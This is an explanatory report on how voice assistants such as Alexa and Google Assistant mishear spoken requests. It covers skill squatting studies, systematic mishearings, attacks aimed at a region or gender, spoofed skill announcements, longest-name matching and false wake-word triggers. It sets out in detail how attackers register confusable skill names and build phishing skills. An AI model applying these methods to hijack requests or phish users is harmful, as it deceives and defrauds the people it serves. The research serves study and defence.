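# How voice assistants misunderstand spoken requests, and how attackers exploit it

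## From spoken words to an action

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken requests. Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant are the best-known examples, and many people use them through a smart speaker, a loudspeaker with microphones and often no screen. The maker's own code handles some requests, such as setting a timer or reporting the weather, but many others depend on apps written by other companies and hobbyists. Amazon calls such an app a skill and Google called its version an action; this report uses "skill" for both. Amazon opened Alexa to outside developers in June 2015. In January 2020 Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, counted 90,194 different skills in the Alexa stores of seven countries. Many recite facts about cats, but some lock doors or read out card balances.

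To act on a request, the assistant must turn sound into words and then words into an action, and either step can go wrong. These errors can be harder to notice on a speaker, which replies only by voice, than on a phone, where someone who taps the wrong icon sees the wrong app open. Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, showed that some of these errors recur regularly enough for an attacker to exploit them. In the attack, which they named skill squatting, the attacker publishes a skill whose name the assistant confuses with another skill's name, and receives requests meant for that other skill.

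### One request, step by step

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the normal process with the sentence "Alexa, ask Lyft for a ride". Lyft is a ride-hailing company with its own skill. The device waits for the wake word, "Alexa", and then streams what follows to Amazon's servers. All the language processing happens there, according to *Alexa skills*, a guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm.

Speech recognition first converts the request to text, in this case "ask Lyft for a ride". An intent classifier then maps the text to a skill and to a function within it. "Ask" signals that a skill's name follows, "Lyft" is that name, and "a ride" matches a function that Lyft's developers have declared. Amazon's servers send the result as a short structured message over the internet to a computer that Lyft runs or rents. Lyft's code looks for a car and returns a sentence of text. Amazon's servers convert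 the sentence to speech, and the speaker in the room plays "The nearest Lyft driver is…".

A skill is a web service, and none of it is on the user's device. It receives only text. Lentzsch and colleagues and *Dangerous Skills*, by Zhang, Mi and colleagues, both stress that developers never receive the recording. If the recogniser returns the wrong street, Lyft's server has no recording to check it against. If the request goes to another skill, Lyft never learns that anyone made it.

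### Names, sample phrases and slots

To define a skill for Amazon, a developer provides an invocation name, which users say to open the skill, and a set of intents, which are the functions the skill offers. Each intent has sample phrases that a user might say, and many also have slots, which are blanks that the user's words fill. Amazon's *About Voice Interaction Models* describes a travel skill with the invocation name "Plan My Trip". Its NewTrip intent has slots for a city, a date and an activity, and "plan a trip" is one of its sample phrases. When a user says "Alexa, ask Plan My Trip to plan a trip to Moab on Friday", the classifier selects NewTrip and puts Moab in the city slot and Friday in the date slot. The activity slot stays empty, so the skill asks what the user would like to do there.

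The message that reaches the developer's server contains the intent's name and the slot values. It also contains a status for each slot and for the whole intent. Amazon's *Request Types Reference (LaunchRequest, CanFulfillIntentRequest, IntentRequest, SessionEndedRequest)* defines this status as NONE, CONFIRMED or DENIED, depending on whether the user has explicitly approved the slot or intent. In Amazon's sample message, a horoscope request for Virgo, the intent's status is NONE. The format allows the assistant to check what the user wanted, but the developer has to add the confirmation question. A separate code shows whether a slot value matches a known entry, which can catch nonsense but not "Boston" in place of "Austin", because both are cities.

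Attackers can exploit some quirks of invocation names. The spoken name may differ from the name shown in the store. Zhang and colleagues found that users open the skill listed as "Scryb" by saying "scribe", and "The Dog Feeder" by saying "the dog". Users can say the name with a request, after a word such as "open", or on its own. Amazon's *Choose the Invocation Name for a Custom Skill* tells developers to pick names that are easy to pronounce and phonetically distinct, and it bars most one-word names, but Amazon does not require names to be unique.

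Skill names can also be confused with the assistant's built-in commands, such as "louder" to turn up the volume, which work without a skill name. Amazon warns developers that a name too close to "weather" will sometimes open the skill and sometimes the built-in forecast. Users can also open some skills without naming them. In a developer post from about 2018, Amazon explains that "Alexa, remove an ink stain" can open a stain-removal skill because one model draws up a shortlist of plausible skills and a second ranks them using context.

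### How the spoken name became enough

Until April 2017, users had to enable a skill before using it, much as they would install an app. At first they did this in the Alexa app or on the website, and from 2016 they could also use a spoken "enable" command. On 4 April 2017, *Amazon Just Made Alexa Easier to Use* (Pullen, 2017) reported that this step was no longer needed, so "Alexa, open Ted Talks" now worked for people who had never enabled the Ted Talks skill. *You No Longer Need to Enable Alexa Skills to Access Them* (2017) reported a test on the same day in which two skills unfamiliar to the writer both opened.

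Skill squatting is possible because users no longer have to add a skill, in the app or by a separate spoken command, before using it. That step was a nuisance, but it prevented skills from answering unless the user had deliberately chosen them. Now a few spoken syllables determine which company's software runs.

Amazon describes automatic opening as more limited than press reports do. It says in its post that a growing list of "thousands of the most popular skills" open automatically, but that skills with a mature rating, or with steps such as signing in to an account, still send the user to the app. Lentzsch and colleagues got a new, unknown skill to open automatically despite the popularity requirement. They first published a skill that tells facts, under a name that no other skill in the US store used. About ten days later, they published a second one under the identical name, which also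 asked users what country they lived in. On three new accounts, saying the name opened the second skill each time, though nobody had enabled it. The sign-in rule is also easy to avoid, since an impostor can leave out the sign-in.

### Measuring how alike two names sound

Whether a recogniser confuses two names depends more on sound than on spelling, so researchers compare names as strings of phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish words. Kumar and colleagues write phonemes in ARPAbet, a code that represents 39 English phonemes with one or two letters each. In ARPAbet, "luck" is L AH K and "lock" is L AA K.

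The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Replacing the phoneme AH with AA turns "luck" into "lock", so their distance is 1. Comparing spellings can mislead, because "sail" and "sale" are two edits apart as letters but have the same phonemes, S EY L.

The measure is crude because it counts every replacement equally, although AH and AA are much closer to each other than K and M are. A small distance suggests that a pair of names is worth testing, but only playing recordings to the assistant can show whether it confuses them. Phonemes still let an attacker generalise from known errors. Someone who has seen "luck" transcribed as "lock" can guess that "duck" may be transcribed as "dock", even without a recording of "duck".

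### Voice agents and tool calls

Newer assistants, called voice agents, replace much of this machinery with a large language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can follow instructions. Developers give the model written descriptions of the available functions, without having to list sample phrases. The model then produces a tool call, a structured instruction with a function name and arguments, which another program executes. For the ride, the call might name a function `request_ride` and include a pickup address and a destination. The tool call looks much like the message that Amazon's servers send to a skill, but a general model now interprets the words.

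Voice agents come in two main designs. The language model in *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents for phone calls, works in a cascade: a recogniser transcribes the caller, the model reads the transcript, and a third component speaks the reply. In the other design, which OpenAI's *Voice agents* suggests for handling speech, reasoning and tool use in one session, a single model takes in the audio and issues tool calls itself, with no transcript in between. (OpenAI also offers a hybrid, in which a live voice model hands the work to a separate backend.)

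*EVA-Bench* (2026), another test, instructs only its cascade agents to treat garbled input as a probable transcription error, on the grounds that agents with direct access to sound do not depend on the transcript. Agents with direct access can still mishear, however. In one case from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a model working straight from noisy audio identified the right kind of request but put "rock" where the speaker had said "rap". The same model often recovered requests that a bad transcript had ruined. The direct design gives up a written record, though, while a cascade lets people inspect the intermediate steps, as Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) point out in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*.

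*From Text to Voice* (2026) sorts tool-call failures by whether the model was right to call a tool, whether it chose the right one, and whether it filled in the right arguments with the right values. A small transcription error may leave the call unchanged, according to *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026). Invocation names are also becoming less necessary. Users of Alexa+, Amazon's assistant built on language models, need not name a service, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-ons*, although Amazon's *Access Your Skills with Alexa+* tells customers how to find and enable the original skills.

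### Three sources of a wrong action

In the skill system, a request can reach the wrong software for three reasons. One is that the recogniser may mishear "luck" as "lock", so the classifier looks for the wrong name.

An assistant can also open the wrong skill when the recogniser gets every word right, because the user's phrasing fits another skill better. Zhang and colleagues found that Alexa and Google Assistant look for the longest skill name that matches the user's words. "Tell me funny cat facts" therefore opens a skill named "funny cat facts" instead of "cat facts", and "open sleep sounds please" opens "sleep sounds please" if someone has published a skill with that name. Of the 156 Echo and Google Home owners they surveyed, more than 85% had opened skills with looser phrasing than the standard command. Zhang and colleagues concede that the multiple-choice format may have inflated that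 figure, but when they asked owners to write their own examples, half of the Echo users included "please" somewhere.

The third possibility is that the request gives no way to tell two skills' names apart. In the US store, Lentzsch and colleagues found 9,948 skills that shared an invocation name with at least one other; 81 of them used "space facts". *Should Amazon Alexa Stop Allowing Duplicate Invocation Names?* (2018) describes a request for "Daily Quotes" that started one of six skills with that name, although the user had enabled none of them. Amazon does not publish how it chooses between such skills. Lentzsch and colleagues tested 50 pairs of same-named skills with different numbers of ratings and found that the one with more ratings was much more likely to open (odds ratio 16). The cause may run the other way, since a skill that opens automatically collects ratings more easily. When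 twelve volunteers rated the skill that Alexa had not been opening in a pair of the team's own skills, Alexa kept opening the other one.

Google forbids identical names, but this only partly solves the problem because names with different spellings can sound the same. "Capital one" and "capital won" are pronounced identically, so a recogniser has to choose the spelling from context. Errors with such pairs could be counted under either the first or the third source of error.

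Better speech recognition helps with the first source but does almost nothing for the other two. User surveys rarely separate the three. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 28% of respondents said they had opened a skill they did not intend to open, and any of the three sources could have been the cause.

### What the attacker needs

In earlier attacks on voice assistants, researchers played commands too distorted for people to understand, or ultrasound that people cannot hear. These attacks required getting the sound to the victim's microphone. A skill squatter needs only a developer account and a published skill. The attacker does not touch the victim's device or the audio, and the victim installs nothing. Amazon and Google review skills before publication, but the code runs on the developer's own server, and Lentzsch and colleagues found that a developer can change it after approval without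 triggering a new review.

Kumar and colleagues compare the method to typosquatting, in which someone registers a misspelled web address and waits for typing mistakes, although here the assistant mishears a name the user said correctly.

A squatter cannot choose individual victims and has to wait for people to ask for the target skill. Amazon replaces each user's identity with a code that differs from skill to skill, so the attacker sees little more than the text of what people say while the attacker's skill is open. To get a home address or a card number, that skill has to ask for it and the user has to answer.

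Users have little reason to refuse, because they have no reliable way to tell whose software is talking. Alexa speaks every skill's replies in the same voice as its own. Major, Huang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* that the light on an Echo shows the state of the device but not which skill is running. Most of the 237 people they surveyed could not reliably tell outside skills from Amazon's own functions. When Zhang and colleagues examined Google Assistant, it announced each skill by name, with a distinctive sound and in a different accent from the one that skills used. They defeated this by having a skill play a recording of the announcement. A squatter with the right name might not need the recording, since "capital won" sounds the same as "Capital One" when read aloud.

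## Which words voice assistants mishear

A skill squatter has to know in advance which names an assistant will mishear and what it will hear instead. Alexa has no function that returns the text of a sound file, so Kumar and colleagues built a skill, "Record this", that replied with the text Amazon's recogniser had produced. A program opened the skill, submitted sound files to Amazon's servers one by one and stored the replies. Because the files went straight to the servers, room noise and the speaker's microphones did not contribute to the errors.

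### 188 words, 50 times each

The recordings came from the Nationwide Speech Project, which linguists at Ohio State University made to study how Americans speak. Its 60 speakers, five men and five women from each of six dialect regions (the Mid-Atlantic, the Midland, New England, the North, the South and the West), read the same 188 words one at a time. Of these words, 76 have one syllable, such as "mice" and "dome", and the rest have more, such as "alfalfa". The collection holds 11,460 recordings. Alexa sometimes returned different text for the same file, so Kumar and colleagues submitted each one 50 times. Amazon's servers did not answer 681 queries, which left 572,319 transcripts, all from a 24-hour period on 14 January 2018.

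Alexa returned the right word 394,715 times, or 68.9% of the time. It always got "forecast", "robin" and "tiger" right, but it never got about 9% of the words right, including "bean", "calm", "coal" and "dock". The words it did worst on were mostly short, although it got "good" right 99.9% of the time.

A word that a voice assistant often mishears is more useful to an attacker if the errors are consistent. Alexa never got "boil" right, and 94.3% of the wrong results were "Boyle". It never got "unadvised" right either, but it returned 147 different wrong results, including "an advised" and "hundred biased", which is too many for an attacker to sensibly register.

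### Errors that repeat

To find words that Alexa consistently mishears, like "boil", Kumar and colleagues calculated two rates for each word: how often Alexa got it wrong, and what share of those errors were the most common wrong result. A word shows a systematic error if both rates are above half. Of the 188 words, 24 (12.8%) met this test. Alexa also got another 18 wrong more than half the time, but without a dominant wrong result, as with "unadvised". It got the other 146 right most of the time.

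The 24 words' share of all errors is larger than the paper's introduction states, because the figure given there is their share of words. Alexa got each of the 24 wrong more than half the time, so together they must account for at least a fifth of all wrong transcripts.

| Cause | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same sound, different spelling (homophones) | 8 | sail → sale, sell → cell, main → Maine |
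| One phoneme changed or added | 10 | wet → what, coal → call, dime → time, loud → louder |
| Compound word split in two | 2 | superhighway → super highway, outdoors → out doors |
| Misspelling | 1 | preferably → preferrably |
| No explanation found | 3 | mill → no, full → four, earthy → Fi |

Alexa did not exactly mishear the homophones, but their spelling still matters because the classifier looks up a skill's name from the text. In five of the eight cases, Alexa chose a proper name, as when it transcribed "outshine" as "Outshyne", the name of a band.

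The ten one-phoneme errors are closer to what most people mean by mishearing. For example, Alexa heard "wet" (W EH T) as "what" (W AH T), getting only the vowel wrong. Several of the wrong results ("call", "time", "what", "louder") are words people often say to a smart speaker. That would fit a recogniser that considers how likely a word is as well as how it sounds, but Kumar and colleagues could not inspect Alexa's internals to check. They listened to every recording of "mill", "full" and "earthy" and heard nothing that would explain the results.

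### From word errors to phoneme errors

Few skills have a name made from these 188 words. To predict errors in other words, Kumar and colleagues had to work out which phoneme was responsible for each word error, which is awkward when the spoken word and the transcript differ in length. Their example is "absentee", which Alexa returned as "apps and t.":

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
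| Spoken | AE | B | S | AH | N | | T | IY |
| Returned | AE | P | S | AH | N | D | T | IY |

The method first aligns the matching phonemes in the way that leaves the fewest errors. Here AE, S, AH, N, T and IY match. The transcript also has a D that corresponds to nothing in the spoken word. The method attaches any such extra phoneme to the one before it, so it records that N was heard as N D. The remaining phoneme, B, falls between two matched phonemes where the transcript has a P, so the method records that B was heard as P.

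It records an error of this last kind only if a single spoken phoneme, either between two matched phonemes or at one end of the word, was dropped or replaced by one or two others. It does not use more complicated mismatches. For example, when Alexa returned "film" (F IH L M) for "consume" (K AH N S UW M), only the final M matched, and the remaining phonemes could not be sensibly paired.

The result is a list of the ways Alexa may mishear each phoneme. To test it, Kumar and colleagues collected 91,843 recordings of speakers in the United States from Forvo, a website where volunteers record pronunciations. They left out every word used in the first experiment. In each remaining word, they replaced phonemes with their known mishearings and kept the replacements that produced another English word. For instance, "should" is SH UH D, and Alexa sometimes confuses UH with OW, so the list predicts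 that Alexa may hear "showed" (SH OW D) instead.

The team predicted errors for 12,869 words. They then ran each recording through Alexa 50 times, and Alexa made at least one of the predicted errors for 3,606 of the words, about 28%.

That is a good result from 188 words, but the test was lenient. A word counted as a success if a predicted error appeared in any of its transcripts, even if Alexa usually got the word right, so 28% is not the share of words with a systematic error. Kumar and colleagues also do not report how often random replacements would have succeeded. For 68% of the words, Forvo had recordings from only one speaker, so some of the errors may come from that speaker's pronunciation or a poor microphone.

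### One recogniser on one day

The 68.9% figure comes from words spoken singly, so it does not estimate how often Alexa misunderstood whole requests in 2018. People rarely say a single word to an assistant, and in a request such as "ask Lyft for a ride" the surrounding words help the recogniser. The speakers in the recordings were also reading aloud for linguists, not making requests, and the experiment did not include an attacker or a skill for speakers to open.

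Context may help less with names, because a sentence that fits one company's name usually fits another's. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of current dictation systems, found that in English every system wrote names correctly less often than other words. Deepgram had the largest gap, 9.7 percentage points, and the only one that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In quiet recordings no system had a clear gap. Word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. Names were only 183 of the 10,776 words in the test, so a system could get many of them wrong and still have a low error rate.

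Kumar and colleagues tested only Alexa, and they doubted that other recognisers would make the same errors, although their method should carry over. A recogniser's errors can also change over time. In *Medication Name Comprehension of Intelligent Virtual Assistants*, Palanica and Fossat (2021) played three assistants recordings of 46 people saying the names of the 50 most dispensed medicines in the United States. *Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?* had tested the same assistants with the same recordings two years earlier, so any change must come from the assistants or the devices.

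| Names understood | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, brand names | 54.6% | 64.2% |
| Alexa, generic names | 45.5% | 66.7% |
| Siri, brand names | 58.5% | 78.4% |
| Siri, generic names | 51.2% | 75.0% |
| Google Assistant, brand names | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| Google Assistant, generic names | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Alexa improved by 21 points on generic names in two years, so a list of its errors from January 2018 is out of date, and an attacker today would have to make a new one. Google Assistant got worse at brand names over the same period. Updates can evidently introduce errors as well as remove them, so a pair of names that was safe when a developer checked it may not stay safe.

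### Speakers who are harder to recognise

In the 2018 data, Alexa was more accurate for women (71.9%) than for men (66.6%). Kumar and colleagues also found that accuracy differed between the six regions by far more than chance would explain, though they do not give a figure for each region. Both results are less certain than their tiny p-values suggest. The gender test appears to count every word from every speaker as a separate observation, but the data contain only 30 women and 30 men, with ten speakers from each region.

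When Kumar and colleagues repeated the analysis for each region, 46 words showed a systematic error in at least one region, and 22 of them did so in only some regions. Alexa turned "pull" into "pole" for speakers from the West, New England, the Midland and the Mid-Atlantic, but not reliably for those from the North or South. It turned "pal" into "pow" only for Midland speakers. Another 12 words had an error specific to one gender, such as "hill" becoming "hello" for women and "full" becoming "four" for men. Some of these differences may be accidents of the sample, because the groups were so small that one or two people could push a word past the 50% threshold. The team then tested whether an attacker could use the differences to target a group.

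Later work has found larger gaps, mostly between ethnic groups and accents. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) summarises the best-known result, from Koenecke and colleagues in 2020, in which five commercial recognisers had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when both groups said identical phrases, so it came from how the systems processed the sound rather than from word choice.

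The gap in error rates between ethnic groups depends on the product. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four recognisers on speech from the Pacific Northwest. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama (Native American) speakers and 23% for Chicano speakers. Amazon's recogniser made the fewest errors, with rates of 7% for white speakers and 9% to 13% for the other groups. Google's error rate was 16% for white speakers and 26% for African American speakers. IBM's was 21% for both of those groups and 35% for Chicano speakers.

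The gap between men and women is less consistent. *Voice of India* (2026) found that even the leading systems did 3.1% to 4.3% worse on men, and Kumar and colleagues' data also showed worse results for men. But *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), reviewing research on American dialects, describes a study in which recognisers did worst for women who spoke minority dialects.

Short commands and names can be harder still. In *Voice of India*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash model did much worse on short recordings than on longer ones. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) measured error rates as low as 12% to 18% for Kenyan and Ugandan English, and two or three times as high for West and North African accents. Most systems had error rates above 40% on its sets of African names, numbers and spoken financial commands, which contain the words that determine who receives a payment and how much.

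A word error rate does not show whether the same wrong word keeps coming back. A group with a high rate has more failed requests, but it is exposed to squatting only if the failures are regular enough to predict, as "pal" was for the Midland speakers.

### Waking to the wrong sound

An assistant can also act on speech not addressed to it when it mistakes another sound for its wake word. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) reverse-engineered the software of a first-generation Echo to see how this happens. A small program on the device scores each stretch of sound from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.57, the light comes on and the Echo starts streaming to Amazon. The threshold is 0.43 when the device is playing music or in a call. A larger recogniser on Amazon's servers then checks for the wake word and stops the stream if it doesn't detect it, but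 by then the Echo has uploaded at least a second or two of sound.

The team put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber, with light sensors taped over their indicator lights. They played thirteen 24-hour samples of television shows, news and speech collections twice each, and replayed every suspected trigger ten times. Two reviewers excluded cases where someone had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander".

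Microsoft's Cortana woke by mistake 197 times. On Amazon's speakers, the wake word "Alexa" had 99 accidental triggers, "Computer" 77, "Amazon" 57 and "Echo" 43, compared with 16 for Google's speaker and 8 for Apple's. "A lesson" woke speakers listening for "Alexa", "commuter" woke those listening for "Computer", "OK, cool" woke Google's speaker and "a city" woke Siri. The check on the companies' servers let through about half of all accidental triggers, but only 8 of Cortana's 197. Six hours of noise without speech or music caused no triggers, and men's and women's voices caused about equally many.

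In Consumer Reports' *Smart Speakers That Listen When They Shouldn't*, Amazon said that Echo devices wake to similar-sounding words "in rare cases". How often this happens depends on how much a speaker overhears. Ninety-nine triggers in 312 hours of audio is about one every three hours, so an Echo beside a television that is on for four hours a day would light up roughly once a day.

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) found broadly similar rates. They played 134 hours of Netflix shows to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. The highest rate was 0.95 false activations an hour, from a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. Most false activations lasted a few seconds, but a tenth of those on Apple's HomePod lasted ten seconds or more. The Amazon speakers also missed real uses of a wake word, activating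 only 12 of the 60 times "computer" appeared in the subtitles.

The two teams got different results on how often the same sound triggers a device again. Schönherr and colleagues found that about three quarters of the triggers on Amazon's and Google's speakers worked on at least four of ten replays, while Dubois and colleagues found that most recurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs. Part of the difference probably comes from how they counted, since Schönherr and colleagues dropped any trigger that failed on all ten replays, and Dubois and colleagues kept those that had happened once. Dubois and colleagues also saw some triggers on the Echo Dots stop working over the three months between their tests, possibly because Amazon had adjusted its detector.

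An attacker would want a way to produce triggers without playing weeks of television. Schönherr and colleagues had a synthetic voice read 50,000 English words to the speakers, and then looked for a formula that would have predicted which ones worked. They started from the edit distance between the word and the wake word and gave each type of change its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{s \cdot S + d \cdot D + i \cdot I}{N}$$

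S, D and I are the numbers of replaced, missing and added phonemes, N is the total number of phonemes, and s, d and i are the weights. The best-fitting weights were 1.46 for a replaced phoneme, 1.30 for a missing one and 0.24 for an added one. Added phonemes therefore interfere with detection much less than missing or replaced ones. The full version also gives a lower weight to replacing a phoneme with a similar one than with a dissimilar one. Of the 100 words closest to "Alexa" by the unweighted distance, 9 woke the speaker, compared with 24 by the weighted distance. In transcripts of real dinner parties, the weighted distance picked out "fresh parmesan" as similar to "Amazon" and "my cereal" as similar to "Hey Siri".

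Similarity in sound does not explain every false trigger. The team fitted the formula to only 255 of its 826 triggers, leaving out those that no choice of weights could place near the wake word. *LeakyPick* (2020) also found triggers far from the wake word. Of the 89 words that an Echo Dot responded to reliably, 52 were at a distance of three or more from "Alexa". That study used a phonetic code that ignores most vowels, so its distances are not comparable with those in ARPAbet.

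Later researchers automated the search. *FakeWake* (2021) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most successful candidates, to generate 965 confusable wake words for eight smart speakers. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) tried the technique on commercial assistants, and its best words woke Alexa, Google and Siri devices every time and Samsung's Bixby 70% of the time. These words sounded so much like the real wake words that a person might have confused them too, so the result is less alarming than the percentages suggest. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) gives manufacturers a way to estimate, before building a device, how easily a proposed wake word would be confused with the rest of the vocabulary.

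False activations are still a problem in 2026. Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle claims that its assistant had recorded people who never said "Hey Google" (Levine, 2026, *Google Assistant $68M Settlement*), though the settlement doesn't show how often this happened. In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) of Samsung explain why these errors are hard to catch afterwards. A line of television dialogue can produce a clean, sensible transcript with no sign that nobody was talking to the device.

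They built a filter that also considers the sound, the context and how the user reacted to earlier mistakes, and tested it on 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant. Human reviewers had marked 1,309 of these as unintended, though that proportion reflects how the team assembled the data and is not a rate of false activation. At a middle setting, the filter stopped 41% of the unintended activations and wrongly blocked 6.5% of the genuine requests that had some flaw, such as background noise or unclear pronunciation. Without the memory of past mistakes, it stopped 55% of unintended activations at a looser setting, but also blocked 21% of those flawed genuine requests.

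## Test attacks with confusable skill names

A wrong transcript helps an attacker only if the assistant then opens the wrong skill, and often it does not. If no skill has the name the assistant heard, it can still open the skill the user wanted, as long as the two names sound similar enough. In work published in 2018 and 2019, three teams tested what happens when an attacker registers a confusable name. One team started with words that Alexa mishears, another with a random sample of real skill names, and the third with mistakes people make when they speak.

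### Twenty-seven pairs of skills

Kumar and colleagues already had 24 words with systematic errors, but testing an attack on the same 60 speakers would have overstated its success. They therefore split the speakers at random into two groups of 30 and looked for systematic errors in one group only, which produced 27 words. For each word they built two skills, one named after the word itself and one after Alexa's usual wrong result, such as "Coal" and "Call" or "Boil" and "Boyle". They then assembled requests like "Alexa, ask Boil hello" in the voices of the other 30 speakers, played each one five times and counted how often the skill with the misheard name opened. They did all this in Amazon's developer environment, where no customer could open the skills by accident.

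The rival skill opened at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs, or 92.6%, though the paper's introduction gives 91.7%. With up to 150 requests per pair, one success is easy to get, so the rates for individual pairs are more informative.

| Share of requests that opened the rival | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 95% to 100% | coal/call, lung/lang, sell/cell, heal/he'll, sail/sale |
| 80% to 94% | accelerate/Xcelerate, rip/rap, mill/no, con/Khan, luck/lock, lull/lol, dull/doll |
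| 53% to 71% | outdoors/out doors, calm/com, dime/time, wet/what, sweeten/Sweden, earthy/Fi |
| 16% to 27% | full/four, outshine/Outshyne, superhighway/super highway, meal/meow, bean/been, tube/two |
| 0% to 3% | main/Maine, boil/Boyle, loud/louder |

The median pair is "calm" and "com", at 68%. For 18 of the 27 pairs, the rival received more than half the requests.

"Loud" failed because "louder" is one of Alexa's built-in commands. When Alexa misheard the name, it turned up the volume instead of opening a skill. An attacker gains nothing from such a word, although the developer of "Loud" still loses the request.

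Kumar and colleagues found no clear explanation for "boil". The transcripts made it look like an ideal target, since Alexa had never written "boil" and had nearly always written "Boyle". The result for "main" is almost as odd. Alexa never transcribed it correctly either, yet the rival "Maine" received only 3% of the requests, while "cell", which also sounds exactly like its target, received all of them. The transcription experiment is therefore useful for finding candidates but ranks them poorly. The team suspect that the pairs at 100% succeeded because Alexa has fewer options when it chooses between skills than when it transcribes free speech. That might also explain the failures, because with both "Boil" and "Boyle" on the list, Alexa no longer has to write down the more common spelling.

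Every target name in this test was a single word, but Amazon bars most one-word names from the store, so a real target would look more like "Test Your Luck" than "Luck". It is not known whether "Test Your Lock" would take requests from "Test Your Luck" as often as "Lock" took them from "Luck" (82%). The team say they built a working phishing skill aimed at American Express customers in early tests, but they give no success rate for it.

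### Names aimed at a region or a gender

Alexa consistently misheard some words only for speakers from one region or of one gender. Kumar and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use these words to target specific groups. They called this spear skill squatting, after spear phishing, in which fraudsters write to chosen individuals. They built pairs of skills for 11 words that Alexa misheard in only one region and 12 that it misheard for only one gender. They counted an attack as successful if the rival skill opened significantly more often for the target group than for speakers overall. Eight of the 11 regional attacks and 10 of the 12 attacks aimed at men or women succeeded.

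| Name and rival | Target group | Rate in the group | Overall rate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fade/feed | Mid-Atlantic | 59.0% | 14.7% | yes |
| pal/pow | Midland | 65.9% | 37.7% | yes |
| accuser/who's there | Midland | 26.0% | 4.9% | yes |
| dock/doc | West | 97.4% | 81.6% | no |
| full/four | men | 51.1% | 11.8% | yes |
| hill/hello | women | 66.0% | 28.1% | yes |
| lull/lol | men | 67.6% | 72.4% | no |

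An attack "worked" here if the rates differed between groups, but few of these attacks are precise. "Fade" comes close to targeting one group, but a skill named "Pow" would still receive more than a third of all speakers' requests for "Pal". "Dock" counts as a failure because the rival skill opened for most other people as well as for nearly every Western speaker. An attacker who wanted as many victims as possible would prefer "dock". The narrower words would suit someone who wanted to reach one group without drawing complaints from everyone else.

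The evidence is also thin, with only ten speakers per region. If the team split them in half as in the main test, each regional figure is based on about five voices. The rates also varied widely between tests. "He'll" received 96% of requests for "Heal" in the main test but only 35% overall in the gender test, and "out doors" fell from 71% to 42%. Kumar and colleagues do not discuss these differences, which may be due to different voices in the test groups or changes to Alexa between tests.

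### One hundred names from each store

Kumar and colleagues chose words that Alexa was known to mishear, so their rates can't be used to estimate how many real skills are exposed. Zhang, Mi and colleagues drew 100 skills at random from the Alexa store and 100 from Google's. Two synthetic voices, Amazon's and Google's, and 20 people spoke each name several times. Nineteen of the people were native English speakers, and each person recorded 400 commands. The team played the recordings to an Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini from a foot away in a quiet meeting room. A helper skill captured the text each assistant recognised, much as "Record this" had done for Kumar and colleagues.

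For each name that an assistant had got wrong every time, they then registered the wrong text as the name of a new skill and played the original command five more times to see which skill opened. They ran these attack skills in the platforms' test modes because publishing more than 60 would have taken too long.

| | Alexa | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Commands misheard ("open" plus the name)** | | |
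| Amazon's synthetic voice | 25.0% | 8.4% |
| Google's synthetic voice | 20.8% | 5.2% |
| People, on average | 57.5% | 10.5% |
| **Names misheard every time, out of 100** | | |
| Amazon's synthetic voice | 17 | 7 |
| Google's synthetic voice | 17 | 4 |
| People, on average | 45 | 6 |
| **Attack skills that opened** | | |
| Amazon's synthetic voice | 10 of 17 | 4 of 7 |
| Google's synthetic voice | 12 of 17 | 2 of 4 |
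| People, five names each | over half | over half |

Google Assistant heard "entrematic opener" as "intra Matic opener" every time. Requests for "Florida snake quiz" opened a skill named "Florida state quiz", and requests for "rent Europe" opened "read your app". Including the word "open" cut the share of names Alexa misheard in Amazon's own synthetic voice from 46% to 25%.

Because the names were a random sample, multiplying the rates from each step gives a rough estimate of each store's exposure. With synthetic voices, a squatter could take requests meant for 10 to 12% of Alexa skills and 2 to 4% of Google actions. With human voices, the Alexa figure rises to more than 20%, because Alexa made many more errors on recordings of people, while Google's stays at about 3%.

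The human figures probably overstate what one attacker could do. The team tested each participant with attack names based on what the assistant had heard from that same person, and "every time" meant two recordings out of two. An attacker has to register one name for everybody, and a mishearing that happens reliably with one person may never happen with another. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on new speakers, but they didn't use a random sample of names. Nobody has done both.

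### The longest matching name wins

Zhang, Mi and colleagues also tested an attack that works when the assistant hears every word correctly. It relies on the assistant choosing the skill with the longest name that matches the request, so "open sleep sounds please" opens a skill named "sleep sounds please" if anyone has registered one, and "sleep sounds" otherwise.

A rule like this is necessary, because otherwise nobody could open "funny cat facts" once "cat facts" existed. But under this rule, whether "please" counts as politeness or as part of a name depends on which skill names other people have registered. The developer of "sleep sounds" can't control those registrations and may never find out about them.

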